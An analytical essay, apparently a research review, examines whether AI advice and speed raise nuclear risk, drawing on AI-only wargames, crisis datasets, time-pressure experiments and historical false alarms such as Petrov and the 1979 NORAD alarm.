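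In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result. They ran three games between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first, the AI players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

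League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets and not from the models. They ran each game only a few times and accept that this cannot settle the question. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. But they report that the new goal was what changed between the first two games and the third, so free moves were evidently not enough to prevent nuclear use.

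Panda and Reddie think the models' training explains much of the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings. Their explanation is plausible and compatible with League and Dawson's, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on that material.

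A third study shows how much the format of a test matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. The model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

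These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because his models made many decisions in each game. His games had two players and averaged about 16 turns, which gave roughly 31 opportunities per game to use a nuclear weapon. If the chance of nuclear use were 1.9 per cent at each opportunity, independent of the others, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The number of turns could therefore explain much, though not all, of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent.

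### Do games between AI models count as wargames?

Panda and Reddie define a wargame as a way to study how people think in a strategic crisis. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames.

League and Dawson agree that wargames played by AI models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight, but they object to defining wargames as requiring human players. They ask whether a wargame would stop being one if Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, played in it. They argue that AI will increasingly inform national security decisions, so future decision makers may well be teams of people and machines. In their view, wargames should therefore be a way to study decision makers, whether or not they are human.

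If future decisions come from teams of people and AI, researchers need games played by such teams. A game played only by models leaves out the person who might question, misunderstand or ignore the AI's advice. League and Dawson write that how a team uses the AI's answers matters as well as the answers themselves. Their argument is a good reason to study models as advisers, but it doesn't make Payne's 95 per cent figure an estimate of what a president would do.

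Running more games can't fix this either. League and Dawson point out that every run of a model shares the same biases, so a thousand runs can give a very precise but wrong answer. In one set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record instead of responding to the situation, which would be a serious fault in an adviser during a new kind of crisis.

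### From a model's answer to a leader's order

A claim that AI advice makes nuclear use more likely needs evidence about what the software recommends and about what people do with the recommendation. The studies here mostly cover one or the other:

| Result | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| A survey on automated threats | Automation changes how people first judge a threat | A cabinet would give in to the threat |
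| A timed identification task | People follow some advisers more readily than others | A president would overtrust an AI system's view of who attacked |
| Experts and models in the same game | A particular model does or doesn't resemble experts in that game | Other models, or the same model in a nuclear crisis, would resemble them too |
| A game between AI models | A particular model uses nuclear weapons under particular rules and goals | Crises led by people would end in nuclear use equally often |

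Games between models can still reveal problems that researchers should then study with people. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Two officials in State A's capital could therefore ask the same system how to respond to the drone strike and get different recommendations. They might decide the system is unreliable and ignore it, or each might cite whichever answer supports their own position. Only a study with human players can show which is more likely.

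## What past crises show about time pressure

A common argument is that AI raises the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders less time to decide, because leaders with less time make worse choices. No known nuclear crisis has tested the whole argument, but leaders faced deadlines long before AI, so history provides some evidence on whether time pressure worsens their choices. There is less of this evidence than one might expect, partly because the largest record of past crises has no scale for how rushed leaders were.

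### What the crisis data record

Political scientists founded the International Crisis Behavior Project in 1975 to collect comparable data on crises between states. Its current dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021 and 1,131 crisis actors (the states that experienced them).

*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) includes a state in its data only if the state's top leaders perceived a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Coders look for these perceptions in diaries, memoirs and speeches. Every state in the data was therefore under some time pressure, so researchers can't use the data to compare states with and without it.

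According to Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, the project's founders used "finite" where earlier definitions said "short" because they wanted to include pressure from the scope of what leaders hoped to achieve, as well as from a lack of time. A government with six months to act can therefore qualify as easily as one with six hours.

The 2003 codebooks grade threat and violence, but not time pressure:

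| What a researcher wants to know | What the coders recorded |
|---|---|
| How rushed the leaders were | No scale; only the number of days from the trigger to the state's main response, with the day of the trigger as day 1 |
| How serious the threat was | The type of threat, from economic or limited military damage to the destruction of the state |
| How violent the crisis became | Four levels: no violence, minor clashes, serious clashes, full-scale war |
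| How long the crisis lasted | Days from the first state's perception of a crisis to the last state's perception that it was over |

The codebooks also contain a "level of stress", which Brecher and Wilkenfeld built from the type of threat and the difference in power between the two sides. It does not include time, so it cannot be used to measure time pressure.

The number of days before a response is a poor substitute for a measure of time pressure. A government may respond on the first day because it has no time, or because it finished its plans months ago. Leaders can also give in quickly. In March 1939 Hitler told Czechoslovakia's president that German troops had taken one city and were poised around Bohemia and Moravia, and Czechoslovakia surrendered. The coders also counted whole days, so a leader who decided in ten minutes and one who took ten hours on the same day are both coded as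 1.

### What researchers have done with them

No published study seems to estimate from these data how much a shorter deadline changes the chance of war. The subject has not been prominent lately. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) has 20 chapters on the project's findings, and none has time pressure in its title.

*Putting the Numbers to Work* (DeRouen and Goldfinch, 2005) analysed crises from 1918 to 1994 and found that states were more likely to use violence in longer ones. This need not contradict the argument about time pressure, because violence also made crises longer, so the association runs in both directions. A long crisis also offers more days on which fighting could start. If the chance of violence were 1 per cent a day whatever the leaders did, violence would break out in about 10 per cent of ten-day crises and 63 per cent of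 hundred-day crises. Leaders in a long crisis can also still face a very short deadline.

*Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg et al., 2025) used data on attacks between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, recorded at five-minute intervals. The two sides usually answered an attack within a day, yet the violence tended to fade after a few days and stayed well below the level of the war that began in October 2023. Quick retaliation therefore doesn't always lead to full-scale war. But this is weak evidence about two nuclear powers in an unfamiliar crisis, because Israel and Gaza had exchanged fire many times and Gaza had no nuclear weapons.

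The study also shows why the unit of time matters. When Klinenberg et al. applied a standard statistical method to daily totals from the same conflict, it wrongly indicated that responses to an attack lasted nearly 40 days. Using daily data to study machine-speed crises could produce a much larger error of this kind.

Researchers could add the missing information. *Introducing ICBe*, a 2024 paper, describes a dataset that breaks the project's crisis narratives into separate events, which might help to measure the time between one side's move and the other's reply. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* adds codes for the president's traits, the structure of the advisory group and the political context to all the American cases. It finds that these factors shaped how much violence the United States used, even after allowing for differences in power and the type of conflict. Researchers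 could also code how much time leaders believed they had.

### Two hundred invented crises

Even a good measure of time pressure would not rule out confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The severity of a crisis is one such factor, because severe crises are more likely to put leaders under time pressure and also more likely to end in war for other reasons.

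Suppose there were 200 crises, 100 grave and 100 minor. Half of the grave crises and a tenth of the minor ones ended in war, and these rates were the same whether or not leaders were short of time.

| | Crises | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, time-pressed | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Grave, not time-pressed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Minor, time-pressed | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Minor, not time-pressed | 80 | 8 | 10% |
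| **All time-pressed** | **100** | **42** | **42%** |
| **All others** | **100** | **18** | **18%** |

A researcher who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that time pressure more than doubles the risk of war, although in this example it has no effect. The time-pressed group has a higher rate of war only because most of its crises were grave.

Researchers can correct for this by using the project's threat scale to compare crises only with others of the same gravity, but the correction is only as good as the coding. Suppose the coders mislabel a fifth of the grave crises as minor and a fifth of the minor ones as grave, regardless of time pressure or outcome. Among the crises labelled grave, war then follows 48 per cent of those with time pressure and 30 per cent of those without. Most of the false effect remains after the correction, and the researcher may be more confident in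 it than before.

Time pressure can also result from a decision to go to war, because governments that have already chosen war often set the deadlines. Paul begins with the American decision to attack Iraq in January 1991. General Colin Powell had argued for wearing Iraq down through containment, and President George H. W. Bush reportedly replied, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy." Bush expected support for the war to decline at home and among allies, so the pressure was real, but it came from wanting to fight while conditions were good.

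Paul argues that shifts in military strength, alliances and strategy lead to war mainly when leaders also feel that time is running out. His evidence comes from wars started by leaders who felt this pressure. These cases show how time pressure could contribute to a decision to go to war, but they can't show that it makes war more likely, because he did not compare them with cases where leaders felt the same pressure and kept the peace.

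### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of a war that leaders had too little time to stop. In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed the content of messages between top leaders in the weeks before the war to study how stress affected their perception of time, the options they saw for themselves, their allies and their enemies, and the flow of messages between them.

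Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Paul's summary of the results, time pressure became more prominent in leaders' decisions as a crisis intensified, and leaders under heavy stress cared more about the immediate future than the distant one. Holsti wrote that time pressure was probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis".

The messages are good evidence that leaders felt rushed, but weaker evidence that feeling rushed caused the war. Whatever the war's cause, leaders would write more about time as it approached. A leader who has decided to fight also has a reason to tell allies, and perhaps himself, that there is no time for anything else.

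The dispute over mobilisation is about whether the time pressure was real. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia's larger but slower army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day of talking reduced Germany's head start. On one view, politicians then no longer had a choice because of the railway timetables.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejected this view in 1990. He argued that Russia's leaders understood that general mobilisation would almost certainly mean war, and ordered it anyway. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, likewise concludes that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately. The political scientist Jack Levy takes a middle position. He thinks that alliances, leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems had already made war likely when Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June. Leaders had little room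 for manoeuvre, and it shrank as the crisis went on.

If Levy is right, 1914 closely resembles one of the grave crises in the invented example. The timetables may have made war more likely in the last few days, but war was already likely before they mattered.

The earlier weeks of the crisis do not fit well with the argument that more time helps. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 6 July, and what *Towards a New Consensus?* calls "a curious lull" followed. Austria-Hungary did not deliver its ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July. Its leaders used more than two weeks of fairly quiet deliberation to prepare demands that they expected Serbia to reject. They then chose to give Serbia only 48 hours to reply, which largely created the time pressure on everyone else.

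### Thirteen days in October

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known case in which time seems to have helped. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers spent much of that first day discussing air strikes, and Kennedy said in a recorded White House meeting that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. They kept the discovery secret for six days. By the time Kennedy announced it on 22 October, he had chosen a naval blockade instead. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

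Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a different and much riskier course. He took part in the discussions, and the recordings support his account of how they began. But he was also defending his brother's decision, and nobody knows what the president would have ordered if forced to decide by the end of the first day.

It is also unclear what the extra days contributed. The advisers had time to argue, and some changed their minds, but they also received new information. On 21 October the air force's tactical commander told the president that even a large strike was not certain to destroy all the missiles. If the new information mattered most, software that produced the same estimate on the first afternoon might have had much the same effect as five days of waiting. Faster software would not have replaced those days if the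 advisers mainly needed time to argue.

The project's coders treat the quarantine as the American response, so the crisis data show that the United States took several days to respond but not that its preferred option changed during that time.

Comparing 1914 with 1962 doesn't settle the question either. The leaders of 1914 had about five weeks between the assassination and general war, while the American and Soviet leaders had 13 days, so the crisis with more calendar time ended in war. But the 1914 crisis also involved more governments, none of which had to fear nuclear retaliation, so time is only one of many differences between the two.

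### Fifteen seconds to choose

Laboratory experiments avoid confounding because researchers assign deadlines at random. Psychologists have generally found that people with less time consider less information and make more mistakes on tasks with a correct answer. Deciding whether to threaten, wait or attack is different, because often nobody knows the correct answer even afterwards.

*Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. In June 2023, the researchers asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States. A hostile state had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour and ignored an American demand to withdraw them. Participants could keep looking for a diplomatic solution or order air strikes. The researchers told one group to choose within 15 seconds and made the other wait at least 30. On average, the first group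 took 7 seconds and the second took 43.

In the hurried group, 28 per cent chose air strikes, compared with 21 per cent of the others. With groups of about equal size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this seven-point gap is roughly 2 to 12 points. The researchers also told half of the participants that they had already threatened military consequences. This also made air strikes more popular, and the effect was not significantly different from that of the time limit. The researchers found no sign that the time limit affected hawks, conservatives or college graduates differently from other people.

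Rathbun and colleagues explain the result by arguing that standing firm is a gut reaction that evolved to deter attackers, while diplomacy takes thought. They also looked for this pattern among officials, using 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. The language of deterrence was more closely associated with words suggesting intuition than with words suggesting deliberation. This is evidence of how officials wrote, but it does not show how much time they had.

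The experiment varied more than time pressure, which weakens it as evidence for claims about AI. The hurried group read "A rapid response is necessary", and some participants may have chosen air strikes because they inferred from this that an invasion was about to start. The other group had to wait and was also told to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each option. No group answered at its own pace, so the seven-point difference could come from haste, from the prompt to think carefully, or from both.

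The rival also had no nuclear weapons and was half as strong as the American forces in the region. A gut reaction to a weaker opponent may be very different from one to an opponent that could destroy New York. Rathbun and colleagues say they used time pressure to bring out intuition, and they do not claim that real leaders decide quickly.

Intuition does not push people towards conflict in every setting. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were more generous in a money-sharing game when they had to decide quickly. When 21 laboratories repeated one of those experiments, they found almost no difference in generosity between everyone told to hurry and everyone told to wait. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the task, so the air-strike experiment needs repeating with a simulated nuclear crisis before anyone relies on its result.

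### From days to minutes

Deadlines were days or hours in the historical crises and seconds in the experiments. A president warned of a nuclear attack would have minutes, and this evidence is a weak guide to decisions made in that time. False alarms in which officers have had only minutes to decide are a closer comparison.

The effect of losing time probably depends on how much there was to begin with. Kennedy could still have heard from the air force if he had had six days instead of 13, but a president with five minutes instead of ten might hear from nobody. When events move in seconds, leaders can't deliberate at all, so the outcome depends on the instructions they gave their commanders and machines beforehand. Letchford and colleagues say more generally that past conflicts may differ from future ones, and that data on how new military technology affects stability are often unavailable.

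The second step of the argument, that AI gives leaders less time, may also be wrong. Paul quotes the political scientist John Oneal, who defines time as short when the time available is close to, or less than, the time needed to carry out the preferred action. AI can change both, because attackers and defenders can each use it to act faster.

Suppose a missile from State B takes 25 minutes to reach State A. State A's analysts need eight minutes to confirm the warning, officials need five to brief the president, and a launch order needs five to reach the forces, which leaves the president seven minutes to think. If software cuts the confirmation to two minutes but State B acquires a weapon that arrives in 15, the president has only three minutes.

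| | B's weapon takes 25 minutes | B's weapon takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A's analysts confirm the warning in 8 minutes | 7 minutes to think | 3 minutes too few |
| A's software confirms it in 2 minutes | 13 minutes to think | 3 minutes to think |

In this invented example, if AI is responsible for both changes, it has cut the president's time from seven minutes to three. But banning the warning software would leave the president with no time.

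The six extra minutes help only if the software is accurate and the president uses the time to think. The time is lost if officials distrust the software and have human analysts repeat its work. Officials who trust it too much may act six minutes sooner instead of using the time to deliberate.

The possible gain is larger in slower crises. After the drone strike on State A's radar, investigators might need a week to find out who sent the drone, while A's generals want to respond within two days. Software that traced the drone's parts and flight path in a day would let A's leaders know who sent it before they had to act. This could break the fourth link, a response before attribution, even if their deadline stayed the same. An equally fast but wrong answer would make that link more dangerous.

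AI could also create a slower kind of time pressure that no warning system would relieve. Paul, who was writing in 1995 and does not discuss AI, distinguishes the pressure at the height of a crisis from the belief that a military opportunity will soon disappear or that a rival will soon gain the advantage. He thinks this belief can influence leaders for up to about three years. If State B's leaders came to believe that A's software would be able to find all their mobile missiles within two years, they might see a reason to fight now even though they had plenty of time to think.

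## What nuclear near misses can and cannot show

A near miss is an event that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have minutes to decide what to do, whereas leaders in the longer crises had days. In several famous cases a computer gave the warning, so people who worry about AI often cite these cases. Researchers mostly agree on the outline of what happened, but they disagree about whether it could have led to nuclear use, because that depends on what people further up the chain of command would have done next.

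### The test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The collection calls the usual story, that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault.

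The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo that a White House aide forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute officers at other command centres noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They dismissed the warning in under six minutes, without calling the emergency conference that would have included the president. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

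Brown was defending his own department, and some accounts differ from his. According to a headline from a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and published it 17 years later. In a popular account, the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that "leaders decided against retaliation", but by Brown's account the leaders' conference never met.

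Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed". Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980. In one, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages, so the missile count changed from 000 to 002 and then 200, and American bomber crews started their engines. Brown called the situation "very serious", but still assured Carter that human safeguards left no chance of an irreversible step.

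### Petrov's night shift

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The best-known details of the September 1983 alarm come from the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov.

Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, a system that had formally entered service nine months earlier. Its computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see any missiles on the satellite's visual display. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not attack out of the blue, that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles, and that the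 new system was unreliable. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. The claim that he did assumes the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on warning, but Podvig argues that it planned to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. The alarm had also gone up the chain of command automatically, and such alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to send a launch order but does not order a launch. Chatham House, the British institute, also treats a preliminary command as the possible next step.

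Podvig's account of the procedures is persuasive, but we can still only infer what frightened leaders would have done in the autumn of 1983. Even a preliminary command would have carried some risk, since it would have allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

### A submarine under the searchlights

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warship crews used practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. American deck logs document the pursuit, but the account of the torpedo relies on testimony that Soviet crew members and colleagues gave decades later.

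Vadim Orlov, the head of the radio-intercept team, says in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) that the critical moment came while the submarine was under water. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. Savitsky then "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

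Others place the danger after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights, firing their guns, and Savitsky thought war had begun. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports a version from two crew members. In that version, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared twice, once under water and once after surfacing, and preparations had begun.

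The National Security Archive (2022) has published an English translation of Arkhipov's only known public account. In it, he described the American aircraft and suggested that a captain could have dived and treated the situation as war, but he did not say that this captain had tried to. He mentioned neither his own part nor the nuclear torpedo, except when he quoted a newspaper headline. The popular story that Arkhipov vetoed the launch goes beyond both Orlov's account and his own.

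### A rocket to study the northern lights

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway. A Russian early-warning radar detected it and by all indications raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares the conflicting accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated its danger three out of ten, and thinks it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. Russia was doing badly in Chechnya, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's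 nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, who had stepped down as CIA director shortly before the launch, told Congress in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert but "not a full strategic alert".

### What still had to go wrong

| Case | How far it went | What still had to happen before nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Duty officers and possibly the national security adviser | Officers believe the display over their own sensors, a conference including the president meets, and the president orders a launch |
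| Petrov, 1983 | The General Staff's command centre | Higher command centres accept the alarm, leaders issue a preliminary command, and they then order a launch, normally only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| B-59, 1962 | The captain called for the torpedo | The order reaches the torpedo crew, nobody stops it, and they fire |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | An early-warning command centre and possibly the president | Leaders issue a preliminary command and then order a launch, although a single missile had been detected |

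Of the near misses, the B-59 incident had the fewest remaining barriers to nuclear use, and it involved no computer. It is good evidence that a commander cut off from his superiors can mistake a warning for an attack, but it has little to do with AI. More barriers remained in the cases where a machine raised a false alarm.

Counting barriers can be falsely reassuring, because one mistake can remove several at once. If Soviet leaders had already been convinced that war was coming, they and each command centre would have been more willing to believe the satellite warning.

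### Luck or good design

In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis, Williams and colleagues describe 13 cases of near nuclear use and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying organisations. In his view, false alarms are normal accidents in complex systems, and officials who blame a cheap chip or a careless technician avoid asking whether the design is at fault. He also argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

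Tertrais (2017), in *“On The Brink”—Really?*, reviews the near misses since 1945 and finds that none came close to nuclear war. On this reading, the safeguards worked, including the people whose job was to question the machines.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to classify them. Petrov's judgement looks like luck if another officer would probably have confirmed the alarm, and like a safeguard if most would have done what he did. His case alone doesn't show how other officers would have acted.

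A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s gives better evidence. Podvig reports that about 30 command centres of the missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. If the centres decided independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that would obey such an order runs from about 0.1 to 17 per cent. This favours Tertrais, although the order was for an alert, not a launch, and officers may have telephoned one another. It also partly supports Lewis and colleagues, because only the centre that obeyed followed standard procedure.

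Sagan's point about coincidence is harder to answer, because most of the well-documented alarms happened outside an acute crisis. He describes one exception himself. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida, after a test tape and a passing satellite confused its operators. Nobody retaliated, which is reassuring, but this is one case.

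### Why a near miss can make people careless

People who survive a near miss do not necessarily become more careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a spacecraft mission manager who had skipped some checks. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the scenario, but the outcome varied. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the spacecraft survived only by luck as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed.

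In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on with a storm forecast. Some learned of near misses, earlier drives through such weather that had turned out well. This made the danger feel smaller and the participants more willing to drive on, although they had the same information about the odds as the others.

None of this involved nuclear weapons, and a warning officer has more training than a volunteer in a game. But it fits some of what officials wrote at the time. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article on nuclear crises, argues that people have failed to learn from them and are too confident that they can control the next one.

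Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in 2012 that a near miss made people less cautious when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but that describing it as one that almost happened counteracted this. Lewis and colleagues describe the nuclear cases as disasters that almost happened, while Tertrais describes them as disasters that did not happen, so their readers could have very different fears about the same events.

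### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Counting from 1945 instead of 1949 gives 81 years without nuclear use and lowers the upper limit on a constant yearly risk from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent. With a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent, the probability of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − 0.036)⁸¹, or about 5 per cent, so the record rules out any higher constant risk at 95 per cent confidence.

The yearly risk of 3.6 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. It is not very comforting, because a risk that high would mean a 31 per cent chance of nuclear use in the next ten years.

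The limit is even less informative about AI. If AI began to affect nuclear risk three years ago, the absence of nuclear use since then rules out only a yearly risk above 63 per cent. Anyone who thinks the older record still applies has to assume that AI has changed the risk little, but whether it has is the question at issue.

Near misses seem to offer more data, since there have been many more of them than wars. The calculation is

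yearly chance of nuclear war = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war.

The 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort* come to one every 6.2 years since 1945. The result then depends entirely on the second number:

| Chance that each near miss leads to war | Yearly chance of war | One war expected every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 6,200 years |
| 1% | 0.16% | 620 years |
| 10% | 1.6% | 62 years |

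Nobody has measured the chance that a near miss leads to nuclear war. The only direct evidence is that none of the 13 near misses did, which at 95 per cent confidence is compatible with a chance of up to about 21 per cent each. Multiplying this by the number of near misses per year gives roughly the same upper limit as counting the years without nuclear war did. A list of near misses therefore adds almost no information to that count unless someone can work out, from the details of each case, how likely war was. Hellman argues in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that researchers can estimate the risk of full-scale nuclear war and that it is unacceptably high. Any such estimate that starts from near misses has to rely on judgement about how likely they were to lead to war.

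The number of cases also depends on the definition. Bennett also lists 13 close calls, but these are close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation, and he adds 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so. Lewis and colleagues leave out weapons accidents. Counting every alarm that reached the Soviet General Staff could make the total far higher. A broader definition needn't distort the estimate of risk if the assumed chance of war per case is lowered to match, but counting every minor alarm as if it were as dangerous as B-59 would overstate the risk. The cases may not be independent either, since four of the 13 date from October and November 1962.

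### The cases nobody can count

Lewis and colleagues warn that there may have been many more incidents than the 13 they describe. Governments keep such incidents secret, and those that release more information look more accident-prone than those that release none. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, but that is not evidence that they have had fewer.

Even in the United States, information about near misses can take decades to emerge. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a false alarm on 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The records appeared more than 42 years later. The public did not learn of one of the May and June 1980 alerts until 2012.

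This delay makes trends hard to judge. A forum essay, *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, may be right, but a list of known cases would show fewer recent ones even if the true number had stayed the same. A reader's reply objects that China's adoption of launch on warning may have raised the risk.

Writers distort the record in the other direction by repeating the famous story of one man against a computer and ignoring the dull alarms that several people dismissed in a minute. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander showing the system to a visiting party official ran it in training mode without telling his superiors. The system sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to the General Staff. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the retaliation procedure. Few people have heard of this case, though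 it closely resembles the 1979 alarm.

Secrecy therefore makes the count of near misses too low, and the fame of some cases makes the typical near miss look more dangerous than it was. Nobody knows whether these two errors roughly cancel out.

Some events would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this hides the worst risks from view. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

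PQ ÷ (PQ + 1 − P).

If half of all possible histories include a catastrophe (P = 50 per cent) and observers survive in a tenth of those (Q = 10 per cent), about 9 per cent of the histories with survivors include a catastrophe. A typical survivor therefore sees a peaceful record and may conclude that catastrophes are rare.

The main objection is that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that catastrophes nobody could survive do not bias estimates from the historical record in this way. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 0.1 or 5 per cent, and the two seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92 per cent in the first case and 1.6 per cent in the second, so survival makes the lower risk nearly 60 times as likely as the higher one. This holds even though nobody would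 be here to notice if humanity had died out. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death.

The objection seems right, but the dispute matters less for nuclear weapons because most kinds of nuclear use would leave many people alive to record them. If Q is 90 per cent and P is still 50 per cent, the share is 47 per cent, close to the true figure. For the use of a single weapon, Q is practically 100 per cent and there is no shadow. The 81-year record is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about nuclear use in general, but the argument could matter more for a war that killed nearly everyone.

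### What Petrov can say about AI

Petrov's case, which people cite as proof that a human must stay in the loop, shows that an officer can reject a machine's alarm, but not how often officers do. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. Experiments on trust in machine advice do measure such rates, but their participants were members of the public identifying aircraft.

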